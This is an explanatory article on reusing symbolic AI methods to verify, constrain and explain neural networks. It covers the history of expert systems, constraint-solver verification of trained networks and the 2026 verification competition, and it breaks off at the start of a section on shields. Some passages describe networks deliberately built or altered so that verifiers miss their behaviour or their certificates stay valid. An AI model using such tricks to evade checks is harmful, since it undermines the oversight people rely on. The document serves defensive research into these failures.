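# Reusing Older AI Methods to Check, Constrain and Explain Learned Systems

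## The older paradigms, why they lost their place, and what reuse for safety means

Symbolic artificial intelligence covers programs that reason over explicit symbols and rules written by people. It was the mainstream of AI from the 1960s to the 1980s, and many of its leaders expected it to produce machines with general intelligence. Neural networks, especially language models, now hold that position. They are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers now reuse symbolic methods to check what learned systems produce, block actions they must not take, and express the reasons for their decisions as readable rules. How well this works depends largely on what the symbolic methods could do originally.

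### Four methods

An expert system applies if-then rules that human experts supply. The standard example is MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group began in the early 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of its builders, edited a 1984 book about it, which includes several of the rules in the chapter *Details of the Consultation System*. Paraphrased, one rule is that if an organism's identity is uncertain, and it is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria.

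A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chains such rules together. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, another chapter of the book, MYCIN mostly ran its rules backwards. It started from a goal, such as the identity of the organism, collected the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it, and turned each of their conditions into a new goal, until it reached facts that the doctor had to supply. Every conclusion therefore rested on a chain of written rules, which the program could show to a doctor who wanted reasons.

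The 0.8 is a "certainty factor". *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, describes it as a rough stand-in for (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it. An expert who thought a conclusion 20% likely beforehand and 84% likely afterwards would write down 0.8. MYCIN's builders also concede that in practice the number mixed strength of evidence with the danger of leaving an infection untreated, and that their attempt to justify it by probability theory was flawed, so the system's reasoning was explicit but did not amount to a proof.

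Logic programming is a more general form of the same idea. A logic program is a set of facts and rules from which a solver derives conclusions. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, three lines are enough:

```
allergic(ann, penicillin).
contains(drug_a, penicillin).
unsafe(Patient, Drug) :- allergic(Patient, S), contains(Drug, S).
```

The last line is a rule that a drug is unsafe for a patient if the patient is allergic to some substance S and the drug contains S. To check whether drug A is unsafe for Ann, Prolog fills in the two names, looks for something Ann is allergic to, finds penicillin, looks for penicillin in drug A, and answers yes. If somebody forgot to enter the second line, Prolog would answer no, just as it would for a safe drug, because it treats whatever it cannot derive as false.

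Planning programs choose sequences of actions. STRIPS, an early planner from the Stanford Research Institute, set the pattern by describing each action through what must hold before it and what changes after it:

```
push the box from A to B
  needs:    robot at A, box at A, hand empty
  adds:     robot at B, box at B
  removes:  robot at A, box at A
```

The planner searches for a chain of such actions that leads from the present state to the goal. By convention, anything an action does not list stays as it was. Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* gives the example of a box that somebody paints blue and then pushes. Without the convention, a logic needs a statement that pushing the box leaves it blue, and the number of such non-effects can grow exponentially. Hidden preconditions, such as the robot being strong enough and gravity being normal, cause similar trouble. PDDL, the planning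 language now in common use, keeps the same pattern of preconditions and effects.

Automated proof, finally, covers programs that search for proofs in formal logic or check them. Formal verification applies them to hardware and software to prove that a system behaves as required for every allowed input, not only the tested ones. Take a road junction with two lights and one control signal. The circuit shows green to the north when the signal is on and green to the east when it is off, and the two must never be green together. An engineer gives a solver the circuit's two equations and the forbidden outcome, "north green and east green", and the solver checks whether all three can be true at once. They cannot, so the requirement holds for every input. Trying both values of a single signal would work just as well, but 64 signals have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and a solver can often rule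 out the forbidden outcome for all of them without checking each one.

### Why they lost their place

Expert systems were hard to build because experts' knowledge was hard to capture as rules, a problem people called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977), the leading promoter of expert systems, already listed acquiring this knowledge among the important problems in building them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that experts often could not explain the basis for their judgements, and that when they could, turning their explanations into rules took long collaboration with specialist "knowledge engineers". Most written knowledge could not be used either, because no program could translate ordinary text into formal rules at scale.

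*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from this history. It holds that if-then rules captured only the shallowest layer of expertise, cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", and treats expert systems as strictly weaker than language models. The record supports this for general competence, but "strictly" is too strong because expert systems had one advantage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that they did not hallucinate, provided that their rules were correct and the engine reasoned validly. However, MYCIN's builders thought the first condition could not be met in medicine. They wrote that where knowledge is "soft", nobody can guarantee that the rules are correct or complete.

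Expert systems were brittle outside the situations their rules covered. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert-system boom with the present one, describes results that were "unreliable at best" at the boundary of a system's knowledge, a lack of common sense, and difficulty with incomplete information. MYCIN's builders recommended their approach only for "closed worlds", problems whose whole vocabulary is bounded and reasonably small.

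Planning and theorem proving had a different problem, which was that there were too many possibilities to search. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 10^20 plans of twenty steps, and a computer examining a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Clever search methods reduce the number of plans to examine, but not reliably. The historian Thomas Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, how researchers at MIT retreated to "microworlds" small enough to search. The most famous was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program that conversed about a table of toy blocks. It answered hard questions about pyramids correctly and looked like a step towards understanding language in general. Winograd later said that the dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program was never robust, even within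 its microworld.

The systems also did not learn. Senator counts this among their main limits, because somebody has to rewrite the rules when the world changes. The problem was worse for perception, because hardly anyone can write down the rules they use to recognise a road. The Strategic Computing Initiative, which the US defence research agency DARPA began in 1983, was based on the assumption that existing methods for vision and language needed only better hardware. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up the programme's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. The breakthrough in computer vision came in 2012, with neural networks that learned from data.

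### The bust, and Japan's Fifth Generation

The boom that preceded this disappointment was large for its time. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into manufacturing configurations. Its initial release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. Most other companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but could not find or afford the specialists needed to maintain them.

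Sellers of "shells", inference engines without any rules in them, suffered most directly. Customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their trade, because collecting it was the main expense. Makers of special workstations for Lisp, the usual programming language of AI, lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines. Even systems that worked sometimes helped little. Senator points out, for example, that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale had described a possible collapse of funding and interest within five years, which some were already calling an "AI winter". By the end of the decade, much of it had come true. Historians disagree over whether this was the first AI winter. Senator counts an earlier one in the 1970s, after a critical British government report, while Haigh maintains that it never happened and that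 AI research grew steadily through that decade.

Japan made the largest public investment in logic programming. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began in 1982, and ICOT, the institute that ran it, declared in *Aim of the Project* that logical inference over knowledge bases was the "kernel function" of future information processing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. The project produced five models of "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum, which records Japan's computing history, dates the project's end to 1992. Feigenbaum had used the project to warn Americans that Japan would overtake them unless the United States made a massive public investment in expert systems.

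The project roughly met its engineering goals, and its machines reached their planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences a second. But inference speed had not been the bottleneck, and the applications were largely demonstrations. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) found the benefit in the hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers the project had trained. Ishikawa puts the number of engineers the project employed at only around 100, so the newspaper was probably also counting people at the partner companies.

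### Two camps

The older paradigms lost their place partly because of technical failure, but also because the people who built symbolic systems and the people who built neural networks competed for decades for the same name and the same money. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, tell the history of AI through this tension and write that the symbolic side long mocked and ostracised the "connectionists", as neural-network researchers then called themselves. Haigh's account of AI textbooks is consistent with this. Patrick Winston's, the most widely adopted early one, never mentioned neural networks, and Elaine Rich's, from 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh adds that neural networks revived largely under the label of machine learning and took over the name "artificial intelligence" only recently.

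Cardon and colleagues also took 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence and mapped which of the 100 most-cited authors appear together in reference lists. They found two separate clusters. To trace influence over time, they compared 106,278 connectionist publications with 65,522 symbolic ones. Their search terms for symbolic work include "expert system", "Prolog", "theorem prover" and "minimax", but not "formal verification", "model checking" or "satisfiability". The timeline can therefore show how symbolic AI fared as a rival programme for building intelligence, but it largely misses the symbolic work that had moved to other departments.

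Once neural networks were winning, some of their advocates became scornful of symbolic methods in turn. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defends hybrid systems, collected examples in Noema in 2022. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had compared work on symbols to wasting time on petrol engines, and said in 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything". Marcus replied with a list of things networks could not do, such as reliably multiplying four-digit numbers, but much of that list is now out of date. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) continues the dispute in cognitive science. Symbolic methods can be useful for safety whichever side is right, because even a network that can do everything may still need something outside it to check whether it did the right thing.

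### What was actually abandoned

People often say that the field abandoned symbolic AI, which is fair if they mean its ambition, since few researchers now expect to reach general intelligence by writing rules. Even Feigenbaum, in *Tiger in a Cage* in 1993, described the dream of a super-intelligent computer as only "partially realized", for narrow areas.

The techniques themselves remained in use. Chip makers went on using solvers to verify circuit designs, and logistics companies kept using planning and scheduling software. Belle lists planning, databases, constraint solving and verification among the areas that still run on classical logic. Expert systems were the clearest commercial failure and disappeared as stand-alone products, but Senator traces how Oracle and other database systems added rule processing as a feature. The title of Phillips (1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies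 of the 1980s, is *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Though a joke, it fairly describes how techniques that worked stopped being counted as AI. Cyc is an unusual case, an attempt begun in 1983 to write down everyday common sense by hand, with an estimated 2,000 person-years of work. It never reached the point of learning the rest by reading, as its founder Doug Lenat had hoped, but a company still develops and licenses it, with some 30 million rules.

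### Finding and checking

Methods that could not produce intelligent behaviour can still be good at checking it, mainly because checking a proposed answer is often far easier than finding one. Buchanan and Shortliffe's book illustrates what an algorithm is with a safe that has three dials, which can be opened by trying every combination. If each dial has 100 numbers, this takes up to a million attempts, but testing a given combination takes only one. Similarly, finding a plan of twenty steps may mean searching through 10^20 candidates, whereas checking one means going through its twenty steps, confirming each action's preconditions and updating the state. For the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, the time to check an answer grows modestly with the size of the problem, while every known general method of finding one can take exponentially long.

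This suggests a division of labour in which a learned system finds an answer, using tacit skill that nobody could write into rules, and a symbolic program checks the answer without needing that skill. MYCIN already had something similar. *Details of the Consultation System* prints a rule that only rules out drugs. If the patient has meningitis and the drug under consideration is one of five named antibiotics, then it is definite (certainty 1) that the drug is not a possible therapy. Such a rule would work equally well on a prescription from a doctor or a language model.

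But MYCIN's history also shows the danger of relying on this too much. The Stanford group first wanted to build a program that would monitor doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. Their model was MEDIPHOR, a system that warned about drug interactions. They soon realised that the new monitor would need far more medical knowledge, since a program cannot recognise a poor choice of antibiotic unless it is itself "expert" in choosing antibiotics. So they built the consultant instead. A program can look up whether two drugs interact, but judging whether a prescription is wise takes about as much work as finding a good one.

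The advantage applies only to checking one answer. Proving that a system behaves properly on every possible input means showing that no counterexample exists, which is again a search with the same tendency toward combinatorial explosion. Checking a single plan and proving a property of a whole neural network may use related logic, but the proof is much harder.

The reason for using symbolic methods to explain a network is different. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed giving programs their knowledge as statements in a formal language. According to Belle, the main advantage is that outsiders can inspect the statements and change the system's behaviour by adding new ones. Rules drawn from a trained network would have the same appeal, but they are useful as an explanation only as far as the network behaves as they predict.

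### What would count as working

Four terms recur in claims about such checks. A specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "never both lights green". A solver is a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements, or whether they can all hold at once. SAT solvers do the latter for true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers extend this to arithmetic and other theories. A checker is sound if everything it declares safe meets the specification. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since one that answers "cannot tell" to every question is still sound. A checker is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no, though the time needed may be longer than a human lifetime.

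None of these terms covers whether the specification is the right one. A sound checker can prove that the lights are never green together, but that proof doesn't establish whether drivers can see them.

To judge a report that some reuse "works", readers therefore need to know whether it offers a theorem about every input or a good score on a test set. Scale matters just as much, because methods that can manage a junction with one signal may fail at a realistic size, as the microworlds did. If a symbolic check prevents 90% of violations, it also matters whether a plain instruction to the model would have prevented 85%. Readers also need to know how much computing time the check takes, how much labour goes into writing and maintaining its rules, and how often it blocks useful actions by mistake.

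Of the two most famous expert systems, only XCON came into use outside the laboratory. It had no mathematical guarantees, but it configured real orders every day and replaced a lengthy process of review and testing, and the number of staff it required was known. MYCIN did very well in studies of its decisions. Its builders had meant from the start to test it on hospital wards, but they never did, and they retired its knowledge base in 1978.

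## Proving properties of trained networks with constraint solvers

Chip makers use solvers to prove that no input can make a circuit do something forbidden. Engineers can check a trained neural network the same way, because its arithmetic is fixed after training, even if no one understands how it works. If some input in a given region leads to a forbidden output, a solver can return that input. If none does, the solver can prove this for the whole region, even though it contains infinitely many inputs.

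### From a network to a constraint problem

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons or nodes. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function to the sum, z. Most verification work concerns the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which computes max(0, z). It leaves a positive sum unchanged (the unit is then called active) and replaces a negative one with 0 (the unit is then called inactive).

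Suppose a small network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which both lie between −1 and 1. Two units compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = h1 + h2. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 3. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the standard method, which is to give the solver the network together with the opposite of the property:

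```
-1 <= x1 <= 1    and    -1 <= x2 <= 1
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
y  = h1 + h2
y  > 3
```

If no numbers satisfy all five lines, the property holds for every input in the square. If some do, they are a counterexample, and an engineer can run the network on them to see the failure.

The proof method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value that each quantity could take. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove the bound of 3, because interval arithmetic ignores that the two units share their inputs. The two units cannot both reach 2 at once, since h1 does so only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and h2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1.

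Splitting into cases gives an exact answer. Once it is settled which units are active, each "max" disappears and only linear expressions remain:

| Active units | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

So y is at most 2 in every case, and the property holds by a comfortable margin. Each case is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with n units can have up to 2^n cases, and one with 300 units can have about 2 × 10^90.

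Only undecided units count towards n. If x1 were between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both sums would always be positive, so both units would always be active and there would be only one case, y = 2·x1. Proofs are therefore much easier for small regions of inputs than for large ones, and most successes in this field concern very small regions.

### Reluplex

General-purpose solvers almost immediately had too many cases to check. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and introduced a solver that often did much better than the exponential worst case.

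Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with trial values for all the variables and repairs one violation at a time until every constraint holds or no repair is possible. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and let their values temporarily break the ReLU rule that links them. In the small network above, the solver might begin with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1.5 to get y above 3. For h1 to be 2, x1 + x2 must equal 2, which forces both inputs to 1. But then x1 − x2 is 0, so h2 must be 0 and y falls to 2.

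Reluplex splits on a unit only occasionally, when repairs fail to resolve it. It then guesses, for example, that the unit is active, and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. In the experiments, many units never needed a split, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that take in measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder and advise the aircraft to hold its course or turn. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few runs never finished.

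### Bounding before splitting

Newer verifiers try harder to avoid the cases altogether. In linear bound propagation, the verifier encloses the output of each unit between two straight lines, where interval arithmetic would use two fixed numbers. If a unit's sum z lies between −2 and 2, its output never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which meets the ReLU at both ends of that range. For the small network this gives:

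```
h1 <= (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
h2 <= (x1 - x2)/2 + 1
y  <= x1 + 2  <=  3
```

Adding the two lines cancels x2. The property follows in one pass, without splitting, because the lines keep some of the information about shared inputs that the intervals lost.

The bound of 3 is still loose, since the true maximum is 2. It would not prove, for example, that y is at most 2.5. To prove that, the verifier would use branch and bound, which means splitting the problem and bounding each part again. Suppose it splits on h1. If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, and the line for h2 gives at most 2, so this half needs no split on h2. If h1 is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this half on h2, and both parts have bounds of at most 2. The verifier has therefore checked three cases instead of four. In a big network, one good bound near the top of the tree can rule out a huge number of combinations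 below it, but the verifier isn't guaranteed to find good bounds early.

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the team's own description of it. The Greek letters stand for two refinements. Where a unit enters a later sum with a negative weight, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU as well as one above it. Any line α·z with a slope between 0 and 1 will do, and the tool tunes these slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can, using gradient ascent, which is closely related to the procedure that trains networks. The β refinement uses the condition behind each split, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, when calculating the bounds. Most of this is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can bound many branches at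 once.

Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete. Adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, though the search does not always finish within a reasonable time limit.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Contestants propose the benchmarks, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit, often of a minute or two. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and running out of time earns none. An incorrect answer loses 150 points, which makes guessing unwise. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

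Interest is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition had thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both years. In the 2026 regular track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 92.1%, followed by PyRAT from the French research centre CEA-List (79.4%) and NeuralSAT from George Mason University (78.2%).

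A language model wrote most of Vibecheck, one of the two best tools for checking neural networks. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nobody has verified the tool itself, so the evidence that its proofs can be trusted is its record in the regular track, where it gave no incorrect answers.

The share of instances solved depends heavily on what the instances are. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 regular benchmarks:

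| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
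| Traffic signs, image classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Nearly a third of all the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without that benchmark, the share of instances that α,β-CROWN settles falls from 93.8% to 90.9%. The contestants also selected instances with the competition in mind. For CIFAR-100 they removed images that a basic verifier could already handle, and for ViT they also removed images on which an attack had found a counterexample. The 93.8% therefore measures progress on a shared set of problems and shouldn't be read as the chance that a verifier will settle a question about somebody's own network.

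Tools have clearly improved on ACAS Xu, though. The same properties that once took up to several days to check now have a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 instances. α,β-CROWN proved many of them in about two seconds each. The prototype network violated the property in 47 instances, about a quarter of the total.

The table also shows that a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, nearly two thousand times as many as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and left 77 of the 200 transformer instances open. Each VGG16 property concerns slight changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel, and these changes probably leave most units decided. The transformers are hard even though their designers had cut them to two or three layers and replaced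 a standard component with a simpler one. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines enclose a product less tightly than they enclose a ReLU.

A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple shows how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, tries linear bound propagation, and then stops without branching. It solved 46.0% of the instances, but most of these were counterexamples. It produced only 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. More complex methods are needed mainly for proofs, since counterexamples are often easy to find.

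### What a robustness proof says about safety

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x* if it assigns the same class to x* and to every input within some distance ε of it. In the ViT benchmark, ε is 1/255, so each pixel may change by at most one step on the usual brightness scale of 256 levels.

This property is useful because an attacker can often make a network misread a picture through changes that no person would notice. But it is much narrower than the word "robust" suggests, since it covers only one picture and others very close to it. It does not cover the same stop sign in rain, from another angle or with a sticker on it, because each of these changes many pixels by a large amount. It also does not guarantee that the class is right unless somebody has supplied the correct label, since even a network that classifies every picture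 as a cat is perfectly robust.

People verify this property largely because they can state it formally. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that formally defining which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard, and that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Xie and colleagues make the same argument with a car that must brake when a stop sign appears. To state this as a constraint on pixels, an engineer would have to describe every possible stop sign in every position.

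Xie and colleagues propose working around the problem by training a second network to recognise stop signs, then proving that whenever it reports one, the first network brakes. A solver can check this property because it only relates the outputs of two networks. However, the proof only shows that the two networks agree, so it doesn't cover what the car does if the second network overlooks a sign. The idea seems most useful where a regulator supplies the second network, which is one option they suggest, because the reference then at least comes from somebody other than the car maker.

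Training a network for provable robustness also lowers its accuracy. The 2026 competition report gives figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ε at 2/255, one network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could also prove robustness for 66.04%. With ε at 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.19% and the proven share to 35.49%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. A maker of a perception system would have to give up a lot of accuracy on ordinary images to get a guarantee that covers only quite small changes.

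No tool proved any of the 45 instances in the traffic-sign benchmark, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. Those counterexamples are useful to know about before putting such a network in a car, and finding them may be a better argument for verifiers than any of the proofs.

Proofs are more informative when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs that describe the encounter between two aircraft, so "the intruder is far away" is a range of numbers, and a property can cover a large region of real situations. Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a network that flies a simulated quadrotor, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its instances. The model of how the quadrotor moves is also a small trained network, so the proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as this model is accurate. The ACAS Xu proofs are limited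 too, because they cover only which advice the system gives. Proving that the aircraft miss each other would require a proof about the effects of that advice in the world.

### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so they round after every step. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, working from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, and some change the order between runs.

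Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, and practical soundness, which concerns the network as it actually runs. They prove that a verifier can have the first without the second. To show that this matters, they built image classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. The classifiers read 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. They then tested eight well-known verifiers, including two from the CROWN family, and all eight missed some of the environment-dependent behaviour. Szász and colleagues offer no remedy, but they expect that a practically sound verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the hardware and software, ideally that the order of operations is fixed and known.

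Somebody had built those networks to deceive, but rounding might also undermine proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. The best evidence on this is in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Lipschitz-based certification needs much less computation than branch and bound, taking milliseconds per input. It computes a number L that limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input moves. If the network scores "cat" 5 points above "dog", and L is 10, then moving the input by 0.3 can reduce the gap by at most 3 points, so "cat" still has the higher score.

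Murray took a certifier of this kind that came with a formal proof of its own correctness, and searched for inputs on which its certificates were false. For three ordinarily trained image networks, the search found such inputs only at distances between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, far below the usual distances or any of practical interest. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, which left accuracy almost unchanged. At the usual distances, the search now found that 24 of 9,549 certificates for the handwritten-digit network were false, as were 2.5% and 7.9% of those for the other two networks. These are lower bounds, because the search could have missed cases.

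Rounding therefore seems to be a minor worry for a network that a company trained itself, but it is a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier, who can change what the network does and leave the certificate intact. Murray also provides a certifier that allows for rounding errors, and reports that it rejects every certificate that a counterexample had refuted while keeping most of the others. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind the certifier, but not the Python program that implements it. Another approach is to verify the network's actual code, including its floating-point operations. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tools for this do not scale well to large networks.

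### Checking the verifiers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof is exposed only if somebody finds the counterexample that the verifier missed. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance of the ViT benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

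Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) cite that episode as one reason for building *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark with known answers. For each test, they picked a point near an original input and trained a network to misclassify it by a narrow margin. They also trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else nearby, so that the usual search for counterexamples would fail and the verifier would have to attempt a proof. Any verifier that then claims to have proved the network robust must have a bug. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary instances so that developers cannot tell them apart. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

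The competition has since adopted a version of it. In 2026 α,β-CROWN got 59 of the 60 instances right, but the penalty for its one wrong answer put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes. The organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples. In earlier years they had let a counterexample break the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct. Now the input must meet the original constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the forbidden range by no more than 10^-4, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the numerical details of that environment.

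These measures catch programming errors and resolve conflicting results between tools. They do little about the gap between exact and real arithmetic that Szász and colleagues described, and they don't rule out every doubtful result. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks and did not enter SoundnessBench. Its ViT result may be correct, but it would be rash to rely on it after what happened with Marabou on the same benchmark.

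It would be better for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a small separate program could check each step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, although a proof with millions of cases could still take a long time to check.

### Language models

Verifiers have proved very little about large language models so far. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), existing work on certifying transformers, the architecture behind these models, focuses on robustness to small changes. The paper aims for a reliable bound on the probability of an unsafe output, which is weaker than a proof that such an output is impossible.

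*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, still chooses the same next token (a word or part of a word) when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. At a distance of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. But it multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor, and at the original factor of 1.5 some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, sampling found no more false certificates, and the certified share fell to 40%. This factor was chosen because sampling stopped finding errors, so the certificates are decent evidence but not proof.

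*BlockCert* (2025) covers models up to the size of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It includes a theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that combines the errors of a model's separate blocks into a bound for the whole model. But the theorem assumes a limit on how much each block can amplify a change, which nobody can yet prove for real transformers over all inputs, and the paper measures the errors on a set of test prompts. It does not claim a formal guarantee for every input. Murray mentions that Lipschitz-based certification has reached models with billions of parameters, but this again certifies only that small changes to an input don't change the answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests that automata, simpler machines whose theory computer scientists understand well, could help.

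The competition's safeNLP benchmark comes closest to a real safety question about language. One of its two networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a tiny network classifies. The verifier collects the lists for many paraphrases of a sentence, draws the smallest box that contains them, and tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same class. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found that the property failed in 662 of them. The proof covers only the tiny network and not the language model that produces the numbers, so a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box has no guarantee, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

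The hardest part of the problem is stating the property to be proved, and faster verifiers would not solve that. To prove that a language model never gives harmful advice, someone must first define harmful advice as a constraint on the model's outputs, which is at least as difficult as defining a stop sign in pixels.

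## Shields and backup controllers that override a learned controller

A shield checks each action a network proposes and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. This is easier than verifying the network, which requires reasoning about every input it might receive. The shield's guarantee holds however the network works, even if the network is still in training. But the shield must identify dangerous actions, including those that would cause harm only many steps later.

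### Working backwards from the crash

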